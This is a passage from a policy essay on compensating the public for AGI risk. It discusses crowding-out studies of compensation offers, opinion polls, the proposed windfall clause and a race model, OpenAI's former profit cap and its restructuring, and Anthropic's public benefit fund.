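This objection is decisive against individual vetoes, but it doesn't entitle the companies to decide for themselves. When a town can't bargain with every landowner, a public authority usually decides, under rules the owners had some chance to influence. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for something similar: a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition requires much less than unanimity, but it doesn't specify which public has to buy in. A majority of Americans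 could approve a project that endangers Peruvians, and there is no world government through which Peruvians could vote on it.

Developers can also say that ordinary life is full of risks to which nobody consented. You didn't approve the aircraft that flies over your house or the lorry that passes your child's school. That is true, but public authorities license the pilot and the lorry driver, and in a democracy you can vote against the politicians responsible. These risks are also tiny compared with those of AGI, and very few people would be asking for a referendum if AGI were about as risky as another airline. Most of us also impose similar everyday risks on other people.

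The most important reply is that stopping AGI would also impose something on people who never agreed to it. If AGI would cure cancer ten years sooner, a ban would lead to the deaths of many people who were never asked. Calabresi and Melamed similarly start from the idea that when two groups want incompatible things, the state has to favor one of them, and if it does nothing, the stronger group wins. A state deciding whether to let companies build AGI therefore has to favor either those who fear it or those who need what it might produce.

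Shiffrin's principle only partly helps here. She thinks that failing to benefit someone is much less serious than harming them, so a ban that merely kept comfortable people from getting richer would be easy to defend. But failing to save someone from harm is also serious, and a dying patient might say that a ban fails to save them. There is still a strong reason for caution, because a government can lift a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, while nobody can undo an extinction. Lifting the pause would not help people who had already died during it, however.

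Perhaps people who were counting on AGI should also be compensated if it is delayed. In one of Calabresi and Melamed's examples, a factory burns cheap coal, which dirties the air of a rich neighborhood. The factory employs poor workers and sells mainly to poor customers. The homeowners could have the right to make it switch to cleaner coal if they pay for the change. They would then get clean air without the workers losing their jobs. By analogy, if rich countries insisted on a long pause, they might owe something to the people who were counting on AGI, such as much more money for ordinary medical research. So whichever side gets its way could owe the other compensation.

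### How people react when someone offers them money

Economists have sometimes asked people directly what they would accept. The best-known study is *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), in which Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed Swiss residents about having a nuclear waste site nearby. Of 305 residents in one survey, 50.8% said they would accept it. When the researchers repeated the question with an offer of compensation, acceptance fell to 24.6%. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), the size of the offer made no difference, and a separate survey of 206 residents found a smaller drop, from 41.0% to 27.4%.

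Frey and Oberholzer-Gee called the effect crowding out. Many residents had been willing to accept the waste out of civic duty. The offer of money turned this into a sale, so they no longer felt obliged to agree.

The design has weaknesses. The same people answered both questions in one interview, so some may have changed their answer because the interviewer seemed to expect it, or because they didn't want to look as if they could be bought. They also lost no money by saying no to an interviewer, whereas refusing a real offer would mean giving up thousands of dollars a year.

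*Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017) reports a large randomized experiment in Germany that avoids the problem of asking people twice. Residents made a single yes-or-no choice about new power lines under different compensation schemes. Payments to the community did not change acceptance, and personal payments lowered it. The paper suggests that this may be crowding out, as in Switzerland, or that an offer of money may work as a warning, because people wonder why anyone would pay them to accept something harmless.

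The evidence is mixed. At least one later randomized experiment on nuclear waste found that economic incentives made people more willing to accept the drawbacks of nuclear power along with its advantages. The research summarized in *Important factors for public acceptance of the final disposal of contaminated soil* suggests that money sometimes wins people over, but not always, and that a fair procedure also matters. In four Canadian provinces, access to public decision-making was important for finding hazardous waste sites. Surveys in the United States and Japan also found that people who thought the process was fair were more accepting of nuclear facilities.

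Payment might do less damage to goodwill in the case of AGI, because crowding out requires some sense of duty for the money to displace, and few people feel a civic duty to let a private company build AGI. Swiss residents, by contrast, knew that their country already had nuclear waste and that it had to go somewhere. The warning effect seems more likely to carry over. A company that promised every person on Earth a large sum for bearing a risk would be telling many of them about the risk for the first time. It might lose support, but that is a poor reason to keep quiet, since the people who turned against it would be better informed than before.

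The findings about procedure may be the most useful. The Swiss respondents answered as citizens of a country that holds referendums on such questions, and about half said yes without being offered money. An AI company that offers people money but no say leaves out something they seem to care about.

### What the polls show

Most Americans don't want AGI built the way companies are building it now. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults about "expert-level" AI, which is close to AGI, and "superhuman" AI. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, although the survey described benefits as well as risks.

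| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never build it, or only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 56% | 64% |
| Build it through normal business processes, or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |

Thirty percent said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while about a third of adults would allow it after proof of safety. So most people who oppose the current course don't oppose AGI under all conditions.

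Other polls found similar results. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said so, while 2% said it is advancing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll covered in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

Which AI policies people support depends on the options pollsters give them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. But the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, and they preferred standards by 66% to 21%. They also preferred standards to no regulation, by 78% to 8%. These answers are compatible,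 since a pause until AI is proven safe is not a permanent ban, and someone might support a pause but prefer strict standards.

We can't tell from these figures whether a guaranteed share of the gains would change people's minds, because they don't compare support for AGI with and without one. The Future of Life Institute's survey contains a hint that distribution matters. When asked about possible reasons not to develop superhuman AI, 66% called human extinction a good reason, and 65% said the same of power becoming concentrated in whoever creates the technology. A pledge that spread wealth widely might ease part of the second worry, but receiving a yearly payment doesn't give people power over the company.

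The survey is also in tension with Bostrom's claim that older people should generally want superintelligence sooner. Opponents of the current course were older than average, and 45% of those wary of superhuman AI were 55 or over. Supporters were unusually young. This doesn't refute Bostrom, because he was writing about what would be good for people, not what they say they want, and respondents weren't weighing a promise of 1,400 more years. But it gives reason not to assume that the people with the most to gain in theory would accept the deal.

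A better test would randomly assign respondents to three groups. One would hear about AGI's risks and ordinary benefits, another would also hear about a guaranteed yearly payment, and a third about guaranteed access to new medicines. Each person would answer once, which would avoid the main flaw of the Swiss study. The test should also include people outside the United States, since most of the people who bear the risks live elsewhere, and it should vary who makes the promise. In a survey by Gallup (2026), only 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, so people who would welcome a payment promised by a public fund might not be persuaded by the same promise from a company.

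## How would a windfall clause work, and why would a company sign one?

A promise to share the gains of AGI would be easier to trust if the company had to commit to an amount in advance. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) proposes a contract that would do this, mainly to address mass unemployment and extreme inequality. It also makes Bostrom's fairness argument, that a few firms should not keep the gains when all of humanity has borne the risks. Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, who co-wrote the paper, had made that argument with Bostrom two years earlier.

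### How much a company would owe

The contract measures a company's annual profit before income tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. Unlike a fixed dollar threshold, a share of world product doesn't get easier to reach as the world grows richer. O'Keefe and colleagues offer illustrative rates that work like income tax brackets. The dollar amounts below assume a world product of $120 trillion.

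| Profit as a share of world product | In dollars | Rate on that slice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of world product. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1.08 trillion, which is $10.8 billion, and 20% of the remaining $1.2 trillion, which is $240 billion. The total is about $251 billion, which is just over a tenth of its profit, or roughly $30 for every person alive.

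O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had earned even 1% of world product. The chipmaker Nvidia, one of the biggest earners from AI so far, made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). A firm earning at that rate would make about $261 billion a year and owe 1% of the $141 billion above the first threshold, or about $1.4 billion. This slightly understates the bill, because net profit is measured after tax. Based on Nvidia's operating income for the quarter, which AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) puts at $77.5 billion, the firm would owe about $1.9 billion. Both amounts are less than 25 cents per person worldwide.

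The 1% rate, about what a typical large American company already gives to charity, is deliberately low. O'Keefe and colleagues want payments to start small so that the company and the recipients can practice before much money is at stake. A company that has been paying for years would also find it harder to tell a court that it never meant to be bound. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so the total owed never jumps and a company is always better off earning more.

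### Who would get the money

The company would pay a separate body, which O'Keefe and colleagues call a distributor. They sketch three versions. In a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, experts in fields such as public health would pick the projects that do the most good per dollar. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. A Windfall Trust would hold the money for all living people, or perhaps all adults, as equal beneficiaries.

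Only the trust would give something to each person exposed to the risk, which was the first condition for a fair exchange. The expert fund might save more lives, since some health programs, such as malaria prevention, seem to do more good per dollar than cash does. But a healthy shopkeeper in Lima might never receive anything from it, so he would bear the risk while other people got the compensation. O'Keefe and colleagues recognize that people in richer countries might resent getting nothing, and suggest that the fund could guarantee each country a set amount, possibly in proportion to its population. This would only partly fix the problem, because a clinic in one Peruvian town would not help people in other towns.

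### Could directors agree to it?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors of an ordinary American company may legally promise away hundreds of billions of dollars, even though they have to act in the company's interests. Their argument concentrates on the law of Delaware, where many major American corporations are incorporated. Delaware's courts give directors wide discretion over business decisions and accept that gifts to charity can benefit a company by winning it goodwill. The courts expect the gifts to be reasonable, and as a guide they use the limit on tax-deductible corporate donations, which is 10% of taxable income.

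The company that earned 2% of world product would slightly exceed that limit, and a more profitable one would far exceed it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signed. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been valued at only $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. A payment of that size would have been absurd for so small a company, but in 2005 the options were very unlikely to become worth that much, and granting them was probably reasonable.

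To estimate the cost, they suppose that in 2019 a company had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. Under their forecast of world product, it would then owe $488 billion a year, which they assume it would pay forever. Discounted at 10% a year, the whole commitment had an expected cost in 2019 of about $650 million in 2010 dollars. That is inexpensive by the standard of Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, which gave away about $414 million in the same dollars in a single year.

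But the pledge is cheap almost entirely because the windfall is unlikely and far away. Under the same formula, the expected cost is about $288 billion for a company with a 10% chance of earning that much in five years' time. Directors would have trouble presenting that as an ordinary charitable gift. The legal argument was therefore strong for most AI companies in 2020, but it weakens as a company gets closer to AGI. The directors of OpenAI and Anthropic probably have more freedom than most, because both companies are public benefit corporations. O'Keefe and colleagues also admit that courts might treat such a novel contract differently from earlier ones.

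### Why a company might want to sign

Even if the law allows a windfall clause, a company needs a reason to sign one. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signing would please customers and help with hiring. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. AI researchers seem unlikely to accept a pay cut anywhere near that large for a clause that might never cost their employer anything, though it might sway some who are choosing between two equally attractive job offers.

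The political reason is more convincing. If one company were taking a noticeable share of the world's income while millions of people lost their jobs, governments would want to tax it very heavily or seize it. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, had a similar worry after making huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined it because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

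Union Minière made its offer after the profits came in, and chose the amount itself. A windfall clause would fix the terms beforehand, which is better for the people it is supposed to benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues think it is also better for the company, because the company would start to earn goodwill when it signs and would pay years later or not at all.

### Could a clause make the race safer?

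A company might also sign because it fears the race it is in. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a windfall clause to an earlier mathematical model of competition between AI developers. In the model, firms differ in capability, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the firm with the highest score wins.

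A disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much firms mind losing to each other. If *e* is 0, a firm is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and if *e* is 1, a rival's win is as bad for it as a disaster.

When the firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's level of safety is

*s* = Δ / *e*,

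up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the runner-up. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. It doesn't dare to be more careful. To catch up, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of the full prize. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of getting half as much, so it has no reason to bother. But if the leader were any safer, the runner-up would do better by overtaking it.

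Now suppose both firms have promised to give away two-thirds of the prize if they win, and that a donated dollar is worth 75 cents to each of them, whoever donates it. Losing is much less bad than before, because most of the prize goes to the same causes either way. The runner-up therefore has less reason to overtake, and the leader can choose complete safety. The value of the race to the leader rises from 0.4 to 0.83, even though it gives most of the prize away, because it no longer has a 60% chance of ending up with nothing. The value to the runner-up rises from 0.2 to 0.67.

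Bova and colleagues find that firms are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from a truce. In one example, their formula gives two firms about a 23% chance of disaster, and both would gain from pledging the whole prize as long as a donated dollar was worth at least 58 cents to them. With five firms, the chance of disaster rises to about 45%, and they would sign even if a donated dollar was worth only 33 cents to them. Firms also join more readily when they are closer in capability or more averse to losing, since both make disaster more likely.

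If this is right, a windfall clause could do more for the people bearing the risk by preventing a catastrophe than by sending them money. Goodin would also put prevention ahead of compensation.

This result depends on several conditions, though. In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single holdout can block it. There is one race with one winner, no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and the winner always pays. Bova and colleagues show that firms would rarely want to abandon the clause after learning who is ahead, but at that stage each firm still benefits from the others being careful. Once a firm has won and the danger is over, it gains nothing in the model by keeping its promise.

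The size of the pledge also matters a great deal. O'Keefe and colleagues' rates would take about a tenth of a company's profit if that profit equaled 2% of world product. If the two firms pledge a tenth of the prize instead of two-thirds, the leader's safety rises only from 0.40 to 0.43. A pledge small enough for companies to sign without much sacrifice would barely slow the race.

### A bigger prize for the winner

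Larks, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that a clause might even speed up the race. Suppose a chief executive owns a tenth of an AI company and so gets a tenth of its profits. If a clause takes half the profits and the company's management chooses the recipients, he gets a twentieth for himself and a large say over where the donated half goes. He can't spend that half on himself, but very rich people often care more about politics than about luxuries, and a charitable fund can pay for a good deal of political work. A rival who hates his politics would therefore have more reason to beat him than if there were no clause.

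This is also a serious problem for the model, because Bova and colleagues assume that the winner and the losers value the donated money equally. If the winner loves the causes it funds, and the losers would rather it kept the money than gave it to those causes, the gap between winning and losing widens, and the same mathematics then implies less safety.

One commenter replied that O'Keefe and colleagues propose paying the money to a trust that the company doesn't control. Larks answered that the objection was about what companies would do in practice, and that management would presumably have great influence over how any trust was set up. Larks proposes naming the recipients in advance, preferably the same ones for every company, and lists an equal cash payment to everyone as one option. The equal payment seems the best version of the clause, because it takes the fund out of the executives'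 hands and reaches everyone who bears the risk.

### Ways of not paying

A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars has a strong reason to look for a loophole. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike made this point in a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He imagines a company with $11 trillion in annual profits, which could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year. If the people who drafted the clause had a budget of $10 million, the company could outspend them by a million to one. When McDonald's sued two penniless campaigners for libel in the 1990s, it outspent them by less than a thousand to one, and Leike isn't sure that any case has been much more lopsided.

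His $10 trillion is too high. At the illustrative rates, such a company would owe about $2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that on escaping the clause. But it would still have vastly more money than its opponents. A commenter made the better reply that legal spending has diminishing returns. Beyond a certain point, more lawyers don't produce better arguments, and the result depends on the judge and the evidence. That is reassuring as long as the company sticks to legal argument, but O'Keefe and colleagues themselves worry that it might bribe or threaten lawmakers and judges instead.

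Moving profits abroad is a more familiar way to avoid paying. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2025), in *Extractive windfalls and profit shifting risks*, find that multinationals in extractive industries book 18% of their profits in tax havens, where they do little real business. This saves them money because taxes differ between countries. A windfall clause could count the worldwide profits of a company and all its subsidiaries, so moving money from Texas to Bermuda wouldn't change what the company owed. Selling the technology to a company that hasn't signed wouldn't help either. The sale price would count as profit, and shareholders would lose out if the company sold the technology for less than it was worth.

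Reinvestment is harder to deal with, because a company that spends its income on research as fast as it comes in may have little profit to share while it becomes richer and more powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues don't want to punish prudent reinvestment, and they leave the accounting rules for later. They suggest that a clause could instead depend on the company's market value, which managers can't easily push down without upsetting shareholders. But the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

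Another proposal is to pay in shares. A charity that owned part of the company would benefit from reinvested profits as the other owners did. Shares might also help with the worry that investors will prefer companies that haven't signed. The company could sell new investors a special class of shares with first claim on any windfall, although this would leave less for everyone else.

A government could avoid some of these problems by taxing the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues don't object to that, and think a well-designed global tax should replace the clause. But they expect a national tax to benefit mostly the country that collects it, and nearly everyone exposed to the danger lives elsewhere.

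### Is a cheap promise worth having?

O'Keefe and colleagues need the clause to cost companies little but be valuable to everyone else. They reconcile these goals by arguing that some of the clause's value doesn't depend on payment. For example, people might worry less about AI if they knew they would share in a windfall. That is a strange benefit to offer the people who bear the risk, since it would calm them without reducing the danger.

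The clause pays only if AI makes a company extremely rich, but much of the danger also depends on AI becoming extremely powerful. If AGI never arrives, people get nothing from the clause, but they also haven't faced the dangers of AGI. The probability that matters to them is therefore the chance of payment if companies do build AGI.

Even there, the clause might pay very little. If five companies developed AGI and each earned 0.9% of world product, or $1.08 trillion, each would owe 1% of $960 billion, for a total of $48 billion. A single company with the same combined profit of $5.4 trillion would owe about $851 billion, almost 18 times as much. Fierce competition could reduce the payments further by driving profits down. Customers would gain from the lower prices, but people too poor to be customers would have taken the risk for very little. Basing the payments on the signatories' combined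 profits would prevent the loss that comes from splitting profits among several companies, but it would make each company's bill depend on its rivals' success.

The companies most likely to earn a windfall also have the least reason to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this, and they warned in 2020 that time was short. In 2018 Apple, then the most profitable technology company, made a profit equal to about 0.06% of world product. Nvidia now earns about 0.2%, after its profit roughly doubled in a year, and a little over two more doublings would take it to 1% of today's world product. Nvidia may never get there, but a windfall now looks plausible enough that a board would have to think carefully before promising to share it.

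### What became of the idea

No AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report, and its old profit cap was the closest any leading developer has come. Little work has been done on the clause outside the companies either. *Towards a Worldwide, Wateright Windfall Clause* was planned as a series on whether the contract would hold up in common-law countries other than the United States, but its author set the project aside in 2023. In *The Intelligence Dividend*, a recent attempt by an amateur to revive the idea, Jason writes that it has "mostly sat on the shelf".

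The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that grew out of the Future of Life Institute in late 2024, carries on the name. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes the original plan, which was close to the trust that O'Keefe and colleagues had sketched. Everyone born on Earth would be entitled to a share of a global fund, and windfall clauses might provide its initial funding. The fund would pay the most economically vulnerable people first and eventually provide a minimum income for everyone.

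Windfall Trust now works mainly on government policy. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls it a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments for the economic effects of AI. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policies for coping with job losses and longer-term economic change, and offers to help countries draw up their own plans. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that in July 2026 Windfall Trust gathered 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international bodies in Washington to work out which steps would make sense under two very different economic futures.

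OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists the Windfall Trust among 14 projects that will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. The trust will use its grant to expand working groups on AI and the economy in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, and to start an international one. The global fund still has advocates, including Yelizarova, one of the trust's founding researchers, who argues for a worldwide dividend system in *The Missing Institution*. But without signatories, the windfall clause can't supply the money for such a dividend.

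## What became of OpenAI's profit cap, and what do company share pledges commit?

No AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause, but for six years OpenAI had a rule under which it could have given away more. In 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computers and staff, so it set up a commercial arm that it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI's rate above the cap was therefore 100%, while the highest rate that O'Keefe and colleagues suggested for a windfall clause was 50%.

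### How the cap worked

An investor who put in $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out when OpenAI announced the plan. If the $10 million had bought a right to 1% of the profits, OpenAI would have had to pay out $100 billion in total before this investor reached the limit. At $10 billion a year, that would have taken ten years, after which the nonprofit would have collected the investor's 1%.

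Very few investments return close to 100 times their cost, so the cap could look like a formality. TechCrunch reported a worry that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI startups. OpenAI responded that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to its investors and staff. If that is right, even a very high cap would leave most of the money to the nonprofit.

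By 2025 OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, judging by the value it put on the nonprofit's stake. Without a cap, a 1% share would be worth $5 billion, five times the most that the investor in the example could collect. The real first-round investors may have paid a higher price, and later fundraising would have shrunk their share, but the cap was probably no longer a remote limit for the earliest of them.

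The 100x cap applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. Microsoft, which became its most important backer, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* concludes that OpenAI tended to negotiate profit caps with investors, which is a weaker commitment than being a capped-profit company. The post also cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged.

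At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times after ten yearly increases and 3,800 times after twenty. An investor below the cap whose stake grew by 15% a year would fall further below it every year, so the nonprofit would never receive any of that investor's returns.

### What replaced it

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the caps. Investors now hold shares with no limit on their returns, which makes it easier for OpenAI to raise money and eventually sell shares to the public. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim on all returns above the caps. In exchange, it received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if OpenAI's valuation reaches a certain milestone.

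In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the change simplified the company and gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion and argued that the nonprofit would gain whenever the company did. He also said that OpenAI had changed the plan as a result of nearly a year of discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

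Under the cap, the nonprofit might have waited decades for its money, and a catastrophe in the meantime would have prevented the payment and killed the people it was meant to help. A charity that owns shares can sell some of them now and fund safety research while that research can still help. This partly fixes the timing problem with most benefit-sharing pledges.

Critics of the change reply that the cap was meant for the case where AGI makes its owners richer than anyone has ever been, and that the nonprofit has given up most of its claim to that wealth.

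### Which arrangement would give more away?

Let *C* be the most that all the investors and staff together could receive under their caps, and let *P* be all the profit that the company ever pays out. To keep things simple, suppose the nonprofit gets nothing until everyone else has reached their cap. It then receives *P* − *C*. If it owns 26% of the shares instead, it receives 0.26*P*. The cap is better for the nonprofit when

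*P* > *C* / 0.74,

which means when total profits are more than about 1.35 times the sum of the caps. The table uses an invented figure of $1 trillion for *C*, and leaves out the Foundation's right to extra shares and any dilution by later investors.

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
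| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The public does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company. But if OpenAI earns $10 trillion, the public gets $6.4 trillion less than it would have under the caps, or nearly $800 less for every person alive. This is because the nonprofit's share would have kept rising towards 100% under the caps as profits grew, whereas it now stays at about 26%.

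OpenAI could argue that removing the cap will attract more investment, and the Foundation's 26% of a larger company may indeed be worth more than the returns above the cap in a smaller one. But in the $10 trillion case, the larger company would have to earn about three and a half times as much for the Foundation to receive the same amount. The extra investment would also fund faster development of the technology that puts everyone at risk, so even a bigger payment might not leave the risk bearers better off.

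The reported 20% annual increases make the old arrangement look worse. If they had applied to every cap, caps totaling $1 trillion would have grown to about $6.2 trillion after ten years and $38 trillion after twenty. Profits of $10 trillion within ten years would still have given the nonprofit $3.8 trillion, more than it would get now. The same profits spread over twenty years would have given it nothing. So the restructuring took a great deal from the public if AGI brings in money very fast, which is also when people would have the least time to make AGI safe. If the money comes slowly, the restructuring took much less, or nothing.

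### What the Foundation has spent

EconoTimes reported that the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 consisted of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. That made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

The OpenAI Foundation has started to give more. In 2025 it gave $41 million to more than 200 organizations. According to IT之家's Chinese news article *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), it then approved $1 billion in grants over about eight months of 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars of that. The $1 billion is only about 0.6% of what the Foundation owned at the end of 2025. American law requires private foundations to distribute at least 5% of their endowments each year. At that rate, a charity of this size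 would give more than $8 billion a year.

When OpenAI restructured, Taylor announced an initial $25 billion commitment from the Foundation but set no deadline. At the recent pace of about $1.5 billion a year, meeting the commitment would take nearly 17 years. The money is for health, starting with open medical datasets and funding for scientists, and for what OpenAI calls AI resilience, meaning technical work to protect hospitals, power grids, banks and individuals from the dangers of AI.

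Resilience work and medical research both fit the moral arguments for compensation better than a small cheque would. Resilience work aims to prevent harm, which Goodin preferred to compensation, and new treatments could compensate people by extending their lives. But the shopkeeper in Lima benefits from a medical dataset only if someone turns it into a treatment and sells it in Peru at a price he can afford. The Foundation hasn't promised him that, and he has no share of its $167 billion.

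### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic, which never had a profit cap, promised part of the company in October 2026, a month before it sold shares to the public. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later, Anthropic told the US securities regulator in a filing that it had already contributed the shares. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) observed that the filing did not mention a stockholder vote.

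The contribution was 846,840,960 shares, worth about $70.3 billion at the offer price of $83, which Anthropic (2026) confirmed when the sale closed. According to Zinner, the price had risen to $88.91 by the end of the second day of trading, which made the shares worth about $75 billion.

Paying in shares has a clear advantage over a windfall clause, which produces nothing when a company makes a loss. Anthropic made a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese news article based largely on the final prospectus.

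Anthropic has only moved the shares to its own subsidiary, however, because the fund is a limited liability company that it wholly owns. The shares will leave Anthropic only when the fund donates or sells them. They carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote, except where the law requires one. If the fund gave them to an unrelated charity, they would generally turn into voting shares, although the co-founders' special share would still outvote all the ordinary shares combined on general matters.

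For now, Anthropic's board decides where the money goes. Once the board approves a separate system for running the fund, control will pass to four managers. Three are Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark. The fourth, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works to expand access to medical care in poor and middle-income countries. He also chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as having no financial interest in the company.

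Shah's experience matters to anyone who wants the benefits to reach people outside rich countries. But he will be one of four, and the other three built the company that creates the risk. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, only directors with no financial stake could vote on payments to investors and staff, because the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. Anthropic's arrangement also resembles what Larks feared from a windfall clause, because a chief executive who helps choose the causes has one more reason to want his company to win.

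Anthropic has said little about what those causes will be. It might make large donations to traditional nonprofits, or "direct distributions to specific populations". The only example it discusses in detail is the effect of AI on jobs, which it had already promised $200 million to study and address. It thinks bolder measures may be necessary. It has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations in any country.

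### More shares if the price rises

Each time Anthropic's share price rises by half, the board may add up to 2% of the company's shares to the fund, counting stock options and similar rights. Anthropic compares this to the escalating share awards that technology companies often give their executives, and says it is directing that equity to the public instead.

The first milestone is $124.50, one and a half times the offer price. The next two are $186.75 and about $280, each 50% above the one before. According to Token Runner, additions at all three would take the fund from 5% to roughly 7%, then 9%, then 11%. Based on the number of shares in June 2026, the first 2% addition would be about 339 million shares, worth about $42 billion at the milestone price.

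The closing price must have been above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days (nearly six months), and the average over the ten trading days before the new shares are issued must be above it too. These tests keep a brief jump in the price from triggering a gift, but they also mean that a crash can cancel one that was nearly due.

But each time the tests are met, the board still decides whether to add any shares, and it may add fewer than the full 2%. Under a windfall clause, by contrast, a company that crossed a threshold would owe the money.

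Even if the board always gives the maximum, the fund's stake in the company grows slowly. After ten milestones, the share price would be about 58 times the offer price. On the June share count, Anthropic would then be worth about $80 trillion, or two-thirds of the world's current annual output. The fund would own about 22% of the company after dilution from the new shares, assuming it had given none of its shares away. That is a little less than the stake the OpenAI Foundation got in 2025, and far less than a nonprofit with a claim on everything above a cap would get from a company of that size.

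The trigger also has little to do with need. If AI put ten million people out of work while Anthropic's share price stayed at $90, the board would have no milestone to act on. If nothing dramatic happened and the price rose by 7% a year, as it might for a good ordinary company, it would pass the first milestone in about six years. The size of the fund therefore depends on how well shareholders do. That is reasonable for sharing gains, but it would be an odd way to set compensation for a risk.

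### The founders' promises and the staff match

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. The new fund accounts for a quarter of that, and the rest comes from the co-founders' pledges and a program that matches staff donations.

Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their shares when they started the company. If each of them has $14 billion, as Lichtenberg reported, the pledges would come to about $78 billion, more than the fund held at the offer price. They are also the least certain part of the total. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the pledges are voluntary statements of intent, which the founders can revoke and which are not legally binding. The timing, amounts and recipients may all change with each founder's circumstances, taxes and market conditions.

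The founders can withdraw their pledges, so the benefit is not assured, though none of this shows that they will break their word. Prospectuses routinely include such warnings, and a rich person who wants to give well has reason to keep some freedom over when and how to give.

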